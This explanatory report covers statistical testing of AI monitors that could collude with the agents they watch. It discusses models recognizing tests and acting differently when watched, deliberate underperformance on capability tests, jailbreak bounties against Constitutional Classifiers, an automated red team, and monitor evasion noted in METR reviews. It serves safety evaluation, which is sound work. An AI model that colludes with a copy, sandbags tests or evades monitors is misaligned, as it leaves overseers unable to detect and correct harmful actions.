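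However realistic the trials are, a monitor can also infer that a harmful action is probably a test if most of the harmful actions it sees come from the red team. Suppose it reviews a million real actions, 100 of them harmful, and the red team adds 3,000 harmful ones. A monitor that assumed every harmful action was a test would be right 97% of the time. This helps the developer as long as trials and real attempts look the same, because a monitor that behaves well whenever it might be in a test will also stop the 100 real attempts. The danger is that a monitor could identify some real attempts with confidence.

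### A condition that rarely arises in tests

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly testing can fail against such a model. The model behaves safely unless some condition holds. The condition holds in a share ε of test cases and a larger share δ of real ones, and it raises the average harm per case by *L*. A tester who sees only the outputs for *m* random test cases then has an expected error, in the worst case, of at least

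$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The factor (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> is the chance that the condition never arises during the test. If it doesn't, the dangerous model gives the same results as a safe one, although their real rates of harm differ by δ*L*. The tester has to give the same estimate for both models, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one. An estimate halfway between the two real rates is off by half the difference in either case. Srivastava proves a more cautious bound, that the error is at least a quarter of the difference.

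Suppose a monitor approves every harmful action when the condition holds and none otherwise. If the condition holds in 1 of 100,000 trials but in 1 of 10 real attempts, there is a 97% chance that it never holds in 3,000 trials. The developer would then report an upper bound of 0.1% on the pass rate, although the monitor would approve 10% of real attempts.

More trials help only by giving the condition more chances to arise. As with the zero-failure bound, a condition present in 1 of 100,000 trials needs about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If the condition never arises in tests, ε is zero, (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> stays at 1, and the error is the same after 3 million trials as after none. This would happen if the condition is that the monitor is confident it is not being tested, and it is never mistaken about that, because every trial is a test.

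An adaptive tester can't always do better. Srivastava describes a model whose dangerous inputs are scattered without pattern, so each new query has the same small chance of hitting one, whatever the tester has learned. But those inputs are just as rare in real use. To make dangerous inputs rare in tests but common in use, Srivastava uses cryptography and gives the people who trigger the behavior a secret key that testers lack. Two copies of a model could be in a similar position if they recognized a sign that no tester could produce.

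These are worst cases, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary training produces such models. A condition learned in ordinary training would probably follow a pattern that a tester might find, such as a type of task or a style of writing.

### What could reduce the uncertainty

Testing whether the monitor can tell trials from real work provides useful evidence. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, suggests measuring how well a model can evade detection, including by recognizing tests, to decide how far to trust an assessment of its behavior. A developer could show the monitor pairs of cases, one real and one from a trial, and ask it to pick the real one.

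If the monitor was right about 200 of 400 pairs, its true accuracy could still be as high as 54%. A monitor that was certain about 8% of pairs and guessed the rest would reach that accuracy, so even a chance-level result can't rule out collusion in about 1 real case in 12. A monitor might also hide its ability to tell real cases from simulated ones, so the developer should try other models as detectors and train some of them for the task.

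Such evidence can lower the estimated risk of collusion more than a large number of trials can. In the earlier example, a 1% prior chance that the monitor recognizes every test and always colludes in real use left about a 1 in 90 chance of collusion on the next real attempt. Evidence that reduced the 1% to 0.1% would lower this to about 1 in 900.

Developers can also make trials more realistic by building them from real work. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. Anthropic does not think this is enough and plans to keep using other arguments, partly because its models may recognize tests more often than its researchers can detect.

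Access to a model's internal activity offers a way around the missing condition. Srivastava proposes running a probe on cases from real use, where the condition does arise. If a probe with sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f* flags a share *q* of cases, the earlier relation for an imperfect judge implies that the condition holds in

$$\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

of cases. With *s* = 45% and *f* = 1%, as for the improved probe for committee discussions, flags on 1.44% of real cases would mean that the condition holds in 1% of them. But if the false-alarm rate were really 1.2%, the answer would be 0.55%. The number of cases needed for a given precision also grows with the square of 1/(*s* − *f*), so a probe half as good needs four times as many. The developer also has to measure *s*, which is hard for a kind of collusion nobody has seen.

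Srivastava also recommends safeguards in training and system design, and monitoring after release. For an AI monitor, monitoring after release could mean separately reviewing the actions it approved in real use. A random sample would be weak evidence. If reviewers checked 3,000 of a million approvals and found nothing harmful, about 1,000 of the million could still be harmful. The agent may have made only 100 harmful attempts, so the sample couldn't rule out that the monitor approved all of them. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on the approved actions that could cause serious harm. If there were 2,000 of those among the million, they could check every one.

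## Anthropic's jailbreak bounty and public challenge

Even realistic trials show little if the red team isn't good at finding failures. In early 2025, Anthropic published results from two large tests of a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. Nobody fully broke it in the first test, which ran for two months, but somebody did in the second, which lasted a week.

Constitutional Classifiers are models that screen users' questions to a chatbot and its answers, and block dangerous content. They do much the same job as a monitor, except that the attackers are people. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting past such safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak is a single method that works on all or nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need help with most of them.

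### The two tests

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first test, a bounty, in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic chose 405 people, nearly all of them from 800 applicants, and gave them ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Participants submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic accepted 85 for analysis. Nine reports had qualifying answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none had qualifying answers to all ten. No report answered more than five questions in as much detail as a model without safeguards gives.

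The second test was open to the public. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody obtained all eight answers in the first five days. Four participants did so over the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

| | Bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
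| Feedback | One resubmission per report | Automatic grading throughout |
| Largest prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline case |

The public and the invited participants probably faced different systems, so their results don't show that the public was better at jailbreaking. The bounty used a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the bounty's participants never attacked it. Anthropic did not say outright which version the public faced, but the topic and timing suggest it was the improved one, which refused less readily.

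Chance could also explain the difference. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

### Counting only universal jailbreaks

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. The prototype failed many times by that standard, since more than 30 reports obtained an answer to the easiest question and four did so for the hardest.

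The same distinction mattered again in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. Willison noted that Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, and that it described the jailbreak behind the order as potentially narrow. A developer testing a monitor has to count every harmful action that gets past it, even if the method isn't universal, because a single one may do all the damage.

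### Why 4,720 hours are not 4,720 trials

Each of the bounty's 183 active participants ran what amounts to one campaign, averaging about 26 hours, so the bounty had at most 183 trials. This gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that another participant of the same kind would find a universal jailbreak in a similar amount of time. Treating each hour as a clean trial would give a bound of 0.06% per hour, but it would overstate the number of trials. If participants picked up ideas from the same websites or from each other, the effective number of trials was lower than 183.

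The challenge produced one universal jailbreak among 339 participants, which gives an upper limit of 1.4%. This is slightly lower than the bounty's limit, even though the bounty produced none. The challenge's participants averaged only 11 hours, so the two limits describe different amounts of effort. If 1 person in 200 could find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 would find none 40% of the time.

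Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs and calibrated the estimate with the time that 69 participants reported spending. Their 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. A better estimate would hardly change the bound, which depends on the number of participants.

More importantly, a clean result limits the success rate only for trials of the same kind, meaning these testers with the strategies they would think of, the tools they had and the rewards they were offered. Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour in the bounty and $15 in the challenge. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with a better incentive, since an answer with half the detail already earned the reward.

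### What later testers found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four later systems, one with the original design and three with successive redesigns. Each bounty used eight questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it obtained answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
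|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 at half detail |
| First redesign | 226,000 | 2 | 1 at half detail |
| Second redesign | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None at half detail |

The original design, which nobody had fully broken in the first bounty, now had four universal jailbreaks by the same half-detail standard. The people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. That average excludes the hours of people who found nothing, so it doesn't mean that anyone could break the system in 27 hours. The system also used newer models than the prototype and refused far less ordinary traffic.

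The second redesign allows a fairer comparison because different testers attacked the same system. Participants in the bounty found no jailbreak that obtained all eight answers in full detail. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. A developer with only the bounty's result would have underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

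Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak, the lowest rate of the four. But even if this version were as easy to break as the second redesign, 198,000 queries would produce at most one high-risk jailbreak 48% of the time. Anthropic had also raised the top reward to $35,000 and started giving participants sample questions with their grading criteria, so participants' incentives and information changed along with the systems.

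In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would beat all its bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company might one day face attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can simulate. Anthropic built Anvil, an automated red team based on Claude, and compared it with the best human submissions on eight questions against each of three generations of its classifiers for biological weapons. Anvil did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

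*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes a bounty on the biological classifiers in which people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anyone relying on that bounty would have thought the other four questions were safe.

The outlet also describes a test with 24 combinations of a hacking task and a guarded model. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on each. Outside experts tried 22 of them and reported success in 11, but only two of those met Anthropic's strict definition. By that definition, the experts broke 9% of the breakable systems they tried. If they failed to break another system, that failure would lower the odds that it was breakable by a factor of only 1.1. Even by the experts'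 own count, it would only halve the odds.

Replaying old attacks can be just as misleading. As Anthropic improved the classifiers that keep people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning, the share of replayed attacks that they missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. In real traffic to Claude Opus 5, the success rate of extraction attacks fell only from 18.6% to 8.1%. The two pairs of figures cover different attacks, but real attackers can change their approach when an old one stops working, and replaying recorded attacks doesn't test for that.

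### Estimating how many strategies remain unseen

A red team that has finished its campaigns can estimate how much of its own repertoire it has yet to use. Suppose it runs 200 independent campaigns, sorts them by strategy, and finds that 12 strategies appeared only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next campaign uses a new strategy is

$$\frac{\text{strategies seen exactly once}}{\text{campaigns}}=\frac{12}{200}=6\%$$

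This is because 12 of the 200 campaigns used a strategy that none of the other 199 did. A randomly chosen campaign therefore had a 6% chance of using a unique strategy, and the 201st should have about the same chance of using a new one.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the idea in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) mentions its use in biology, where researchers use the chance of finding a new genetic variant to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

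The estimate is good on average, exceeding the true chance by at most 1/*n*, or half a percentage point here. A single estimate can be further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds however the strategies are distributed: with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

$$\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

With 200 campaigns and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is 36 percentage points, so the range runs from zero to 42%. The typical error is much smaller, probably two or three points, but a developer who wanted a guaranteed margin of six points would need about 7,000 campaigns.

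The estimate also depends on how finely the red team sorts its strategies. If the team counts every small variation as a separate strategy, nearly every strategy will appear only once and the estimate will approach 100%. The team should therefore set the categories before counting.

A new strategy may not succeed. If the monitor caught the agent in all 200 campaigns, the zero-failure bound on the chance that the next campaign succeeds is 1.5%, which already accounts for new strategies. But a quarter of the new strategies could still work, since 1.5% is a quarter of 6%. An attacker who knew which new strategies worked would use one every time, so neither percentage would apply.

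The estimate doesn't apply to stronger testers, because it assumes that every campaign, past and future, is an independent draw from the same distribution. A strategy that these testers would never think of has zero probability of appearing in their campaigns, however many they run. They could run 2,000 campaigns, see every strategy they find at least twice and get an estimate of zero, while another team succeeds on its first day with a strategy they never tried.

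Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with human testers suggests how much a list can leave out. Claude sorted samples of their attacks into 54 types. Both groups used 30 of the types, only the humans used 18, and only Anvil used six. The types that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only the humans used. A Good-Turing estimate based on the human attacks would have covered Anvil's six types only if the humans would eventually have tried them.

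### Checking a red team's strength

A developer can plant faults as a positive control and count how many the red team finds. The first bounty included such a fault by accident. A software bug let participants see a little more of an answer after the classifier had flagged it, and this made one report seem at first to contain a universal jailbreak. Participants could therefore exploit such a fault, but a single accident can't show how often they would. A team that found eight of ten planted faults would have an estimated success rate of 80%, with a lower 95% limit of 49%. Both figures apply only to faults like the planted ones, and a model more capable than the people who planted them might exploit a kind they would never have thought of.

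Hiring a second team shows what the first one missed and allows an estimate of what both missed. Anvil used 36 types of attack, including 30 of the 48 (62.5%) that the human testers used. If it also found 62.5% of all the types that exist, the total would be about 58, four more than the 54 that anyone used.

The true number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every type is equally easy to find. But both teams find the obvious types, just as separately written programs fail on the same hard inputs. Researchers can also give Anvil starting strategies, which increases the overlap. Two human teams would share any limits common to human testers, so close agreement between them could make an incomplete list look complete.

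A red team's results can depend as much on its access as on its skill. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers early prototypes and several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected, and says that this helped them find more sophisticated weaknesses. An outside team without such access may do poorly even if it is skilled.

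More time and money help a team carry out the strategies it can think of, but they help less if the team can't find the right one. In a test of whether attackers could extract hidden reasoning, human experts needed about 102,200 requests to find the first substantial leak, while Anvil needed 435. Doubling the human budget from 50,000 requests to 100,000 would still have revealed no substantial leak. The effort needed to break a safeguard is more informative for comparing its versions than whether a fixed budget was enough. When Anthropic updated the classifiers for Claude Opus 5.5, the number of requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded rose from 2,631 to 9,003.

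The red team can also plot the number of strategies it has discovered against its effort. The Good-Turing estimate is the slope of this curve, so at 6% the next 50 campaigns should reveal at most about three new strategies. If the curve is still rising, the red team stopped too early. A flat curve may only mean that the testers have run out of ideas, and it can start rising again when someone new joins. A curve that counts only complete successes may give no warning. In the public challenge, that curve stayed at zero for five days, and then four participants succeeded within two days.

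When a deployed model is more capable than its testers, a developer could learn more by running the same red team on a series of models and checking whether the pass rate rises with their ability. 智东西 reports that Anvil usually succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. If the pass rate does rise, a clean result from a weaker model offers little reassurance. The series can end with the agent's own model, so that the red team is at least as capable as the agent it stands in for.

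A model that is able to find attacks still has to use that ability. When the model behind Anvil kept its own safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of its sessions, and a careless developer could have mistaken the lack of successful attacks for a strong defense. Better tools also matter. Anvil succeeded in 118 of 124 hacking tasks, while Anthropic's previous automated system succeeded in 75 with a similar budget.

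Collusion is also difficult to red-team because, if the agent and its monitor share an aim, a third copy working as the red team may share it too and could hold back attacks that would expose the other two. A developer can compare the copy's results with those of an unrelated model, but a weaker one may do worse even when the copy is holding back.

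## A worked test plan for a monitor that is a copy of the model it watches

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent and uses a second copy of the same model to monitor it. The developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the monitor lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's harmful attempts. The following plan is hypothetical, and its inputs, such as the number of strategies and the quality of the judge, are illustrative.

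### Adding up the trials

With a perfect judge and one kind of attempt, the zero-failure formula gives 2,995 clean trials. This plan needs more because the agent's model writes the attempts itself, so a judge has to work out from each transcript whether the agent attempted harm and whether the monitor let it through. If the red team scripted every harmful action, a program could check the verdicts almost perfectly, but scripted actions might lack whatever sign a copy would respond to. If the judge recognizes 80% of failures, a monitor that lets through 1 in 1,000 attempts produces a recorded failure in 1 of 1,250 trials, and the developer needs 3,744 clean trials.

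Those trials bound the average pass rate over the red team's mix of attempts. If the red team divided them among ten strategies, each would get about 374, and a clean result would still allow a pass rate of 1% for any one strategy. An agent that always used that strategy could succeed ten times as often as the developer claims. The plan therefore requires 3,744 clean trials of each strategy, or 37,440 in total. The bound then holds for any mixture of the ten, so the developer doesn't need to know how often the agent would use each one.

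| Requirement | Clean trials |
|---|---|
| One strategy, perfect judge | 2,995 |
| One strategy, judge that recognizes 80% of failures | 3,744 |
| Ten strategies, each with its own bound | 37,440 |
| Ten strategies, with an allowance for error in the 80% | 46,100 |

Running ten tests at 95% confidence requires no further correction in this plan, because the developer makes a single claim about all ten strategies, and only if all ten are clean. The claim is false if at least one strategy has a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 or more. That strategy has at most a 5% chance of a clean result, and requiring the other nine to be clean as well can only make a false claim less likely. A correction would be necessary if the developer could claim the bound for whichever strategies came through clean, because the chance of at least one false result could reach 40%. Each test would then need 99.5% confidence,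 which takes 66,210 trials in total.

The last row of the table allows for the 80% being an estimate. Splitting the 5% chance of error equally between the judge and the trials, as before, raises the number of trials to 4,610 per strategy. To show that the judge recognizes at least 80% of failures, the red team could plant 100 failures of each kind, and the judge would have to find at least 89 of each 100.

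A judge also has to see the right transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using a first scan that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known cases shows, at 95% confidence, only that the search detects at least 47% of such cases. The detection rate may be even lower for unfamiliar kinds of incidents, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

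At ten minutes each, 37,440 trials would take 260 days on one machine, or less than three days on 100 machines. The red team will probably run out of independent attempts before it runs out of machine time, especially if each trial has to be a whole campaign. Even if the plan succeeds, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through could be as high as 9.5% if nobody reacts to the attempts the monitor catches.

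### When cautious assumptions stop being cautious

AI control evaluations usually assume the worst about the agent, because a claim that holds in the worst case should also hold in milder ones. But each of the usual assumptions can make a monitor look better than it is.

The developer assumes, for instance, that the watched agent always attempts harm. This greatly overestimates the overall risk if the agent attempts harm in only 1 of 10,000 tasks. It can also lead the developer to underestimate how often the monitor passes an attack, because an agent that attacks in every task attacks even when it is likely to be caught. Suppose 1 task in 100 offers an opening in which the monitor passes 1 attempt in 10, and the monitor catches everything in the other tasks. An agent that always attacks succeeds in 1 of 1,000 attempts, while an agent that waits for an opening succeeds in 1 of 10. If every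 task contains an attack, the monitor could also get a perfect score by flagging everything, so the trials have to include harmless work and the developer has to report the false alarms.

Counting every pass as collusion is safe for an upper bound, because the pass rate includes honest misses, but it can mislead in a comparison. Suppose retraining reduces a monitor's honest misses from 9 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, while its collusion rate stays at 1 in 10,000. The pass rate falls from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and a developer who treats every pass as collusion would wrongly report a fivefold drop in collusion. The pass rate also leaves out collusion that doesn't involve passing an action, such as making flags less useful to the people who read them.

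Unclear outcomes usually count as failures, which raises the bound, often by a lot. If 1% of outcomes are unclear, each strategy will have about 37 counted failures and no monitor can succeed. Counting unclear outcomes as failures is cautious only if the developer does it for both planted failures and real trials. Suppose the judge marks 70 of 100 planted failures as failures and another 20 as unclear. Its sensitivity is 90% if every unclear trial counts as a failure. If reviewers may later reclassify unclear trials as catches, its sensitivity could be as low as 70%.

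When it is unclear whether the agent attempted anything, the run may not have tested the monitor. The developer should exclude such runs, and whoever decides which to exclude shouldn't know the monitor's verdict. If 10% of runs contain no real attempt, the red team needs 4,160 runs per strategy to get 3,744 trials.

A red team that knows how the monitor works should do better than an agent that doesn't, so full documentation is the minimum the red team needs. A copy of the monitor may still know things about it that no document contains, because the two have the same weights and the copy may be able to predict the monitor's reaction from its own. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that models may understand how people oversee them better than researchers believe.

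Finally, the developer assumes that the attacker uses its best strategy. A bound on the pass rate of the best strategy covers all the others, but the plan bounds only the ten strategies on the red team's list. It doesn't cover strategies that nobody tried. It also doesn't cover the best version of a listed strategy, because 3,744 trials bound the average over the versions that the red team used. A small pilot might seem to save trials by showing which strategy to test, but it would rarely identify the best one. With 100 trials of each, a strategy with a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 would show no passes about 90% of the time.

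None of these assumptions helps with actions that never reach the monitor. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI could monitor only about 75% to 94% of what agents running GPT-5.5 or a stronger model did inside the company. If the same percentages applied to harmful actions, at least 6% would get through even with a perfect monitor, which is 60 times the rate in the plan. Anthropic made a related correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication, clarifying that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. A component's pass rate is a cautious estimate for the whole system only if every action reaches that component.

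### Whether every monitor would fail

A developer could reasonably object that so many pessimistic assumptions would make every system fail, and this objection is partly right. A monitor with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 on every strategy is ten times better than the claim requires, but has only a 5% chance of completing 37,440 trials without a recorded failure. To have a 50% chance, a monitor would need a pass rate of about 1 in 43,000.

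The plan can also fail to distinguish a good monitor from a bad one, just as a red team that beats safe and unsafe systems equally often does not separate them. A monitor that never fails on nine strategies but lets through 1 in 1,000 attempts on the tenth has the same 5% chance of success as the good monitor. But it lets through ten times as many attempts from an attacker that uses its best strategy.

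Most of this problem comes from requiring zero failures. The table shows the effect of allowing a few failures per strategy and adding enough trials to keep 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed per strategy | Total trials | Chance of success, 1 in 10,000 on every strategy | Chance of success, 1 in 1,000 on one strategy and none elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37,440 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 59,280 | 42% | 5% |
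| 2 | 78,680 | 77% | 5% |
| 3 | 96,900 | 92% | 5% |

Allowing three failures takes about 2.6 times as many trials, and a good monitor then usually succeeds. A developer who can run only 37,440 trials would do better to cut the number of strategies or claim a higher pass rate than to use a test that almost every monitor fails.

More trials don't test the assumption that the agent always attempts harm. In the earlier example of simulated deployments, 700,000 tasks without an attempt gave an upper bound of about 1 attempt per 190,000 tasks. Replacing "always" with that bound makes the estimated risk about 190,000 times lower. Because this assumption changes the result so much, the developer should report the estimate both with and without it.

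The objection is weaker where a pessimistic assumption covers something that the model might hide. The developer can measure how many planted failures the judge recognizes, so there is no need to assume a very low figure. It is much harder to measure how often the agent would attempt harm when it believes nobody is watching, because the agent may realize it is in a simulation. The 190,000-fold reduction is therefore only as reliable as the simulation. Without the pessimistic assumption, the developer has to trust that the agent didn't behave better because it knew it was being tested.

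### When to stop testing

Extending a test after a failure raises the chance of a false claim, as in the earlier example of 299 and 473 trials. Repeated extensions raise it further, so the developer has to decide in advance when the test ends. Suppose one strategy has a failure in its first 3,744 trials and the developer extends the test to 5,928 trials, the number required for a test that allows one failure. After a second failure the developer extends it to 7,868, and after a third to 9,690. Each of these tests would be valid if the developer had chosen it at the start. Together they give a monitor with a pass rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 a 10.8% chance of approval instead of 5%. A developer who kept extending the test would eventually approve that monitor, because at some point the number of failures would happen to be low enough.

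A plan can allow an extension if it splits the 5% between the two chances to pass. For example, the developer could approve the monitor after 4,610 trials with no failures or, if exactly one fails, extend the test to 6,963 trials and approve the monitor if there are no further failures. Each route has at most a 2.5% chance of approving a monitor that doesn't meet the claim, so the total stays within 5%.

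Stopping early is less of a problem. If every trial so far is clean, the developer can stop and claim a looser bound, such as about 1 in 530 after 2,000 trials of a strategy. The developer can also stop at the first failure and accept that the plan has failed. Stopping then saves money and can't produce a false approval.

Kaur recommends that developers register the kinds of harm, the rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy. Kaur takes the idea from medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to require trials of adequate size with plans registered beforehand. For a monitor, the plan should also specify the strategies, how unclear outcomes will be treated and how many failures are allowed. Otherwise a developer could redefine a strategy after a failed trial to exclude that trial.

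### Patches and new versions

If a trial fails and the developer retrains the monitor, the count of clean trials returns to zero for all ten strategies, because retraining may have made the monitor worse at the other nine. If the developer instead leaves the monitor unchanged and adds a fixed rule that only blocks additional actions, any attempt that the monitor caught before would still fail. The clean trials of the other nine strategies then remain valid, as long as the agent doesn't change its behavior in response to the rule. The strategy that failed still needs new trials, since the rule may stop only the exact attempt that revealed the problem.

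Starting again from zero after each patch isn't quite enough if the developer can do it repeatedly, because each round is another chance of a lucky clean run. If every patch left one strategy with a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a false approval could reach about 51% after 14 rounds. To keep the total below 5%, the developer could allow 2.5% for the first round, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving the allowance for each round after that. The first three rounds would take 4,610, 5,476 and 6,342 trials per strategy, and each later round would take about 866 more than the one before.

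Outsiders often can't tell how much a patch has changed. Claims Journal reports that METR found several weaknesses when it tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR has not evaluated that claim. The original finding is therefore out of date, and nobody outside the company has tested the patched monitoring.

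Improvements can make earlier trials obsolete too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents and added a new classifier to some of its training environments. Both changes probably help, but trials run before them tested a different system, and an agent trained with the new classifier may behave differently from its predecessor.

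A new version of the model matters more when the monitor is a copy, because the developer usually replaces the agent and the monitor together. If the developer updates only the agent, the two are no longer copies, and the old trials don't apply to the new pair either. A good record with earlier versions can raise the developer's prior confidence in the new version, but the earlier trials don't count toward the 37,440 required.

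### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR reached a judgment about real models without anything like these trials. It was reviewing Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. Part of the report argues that misaligned models, meaning models whose aims conflict with what their developer intended, posed little risk of a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

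The review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic rated its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had a pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, though it considered severe misalignment of this kind very unlikely. This case is the most relevant to collusion because the model's copies could share the misalignment. Showing a pass rate below 1 in 1,000 would support a far stronger claim than "somewhat likely".

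An argument from limited capabilities avoids the hardest questions about collusion, because if a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, its aims matter much less, and so does whether its monitor would collude with it. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic also cited its models' limits on long software tasks, and separately argued that the models had little opportunity to collude.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives some direct evidence for such limits. In one test, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic in place of a model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends on models having to write out their plans, and they can do more and more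 reasoning without writing anything down.

A model might also underperform on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or to be monitored less. Anthropic considers this possible, according to Business Standard. Anthropic's report lists it as a limitation, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow. A developer who relies on a model's limited capabilities therefore still has to worry that the model recognizes tests.

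An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited may not hold for long, even if it is sound now. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, although Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a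 few months.

As models become more capable, developers have to rely more on monitors. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case sketch from February 2026 describes open problems in justifying the use of monitors that may themselves be untrustworthy.

The test plan and METR's argument address different parts of the same risk. A catastrophe requires the agent to make an attempt, the monitor to pass it, and the agent to be able to finish it. If the monitor passes 1 in 1,000 attempts and the agent can finish 1 in 1,000 of those, about one attempt in a million ends in catastrophe. If a later model can almost always finish, the pass rate has to fall to one in a million to keep the risk the same, and testing for that rate across ten strategies would take about 37 million clean trials.
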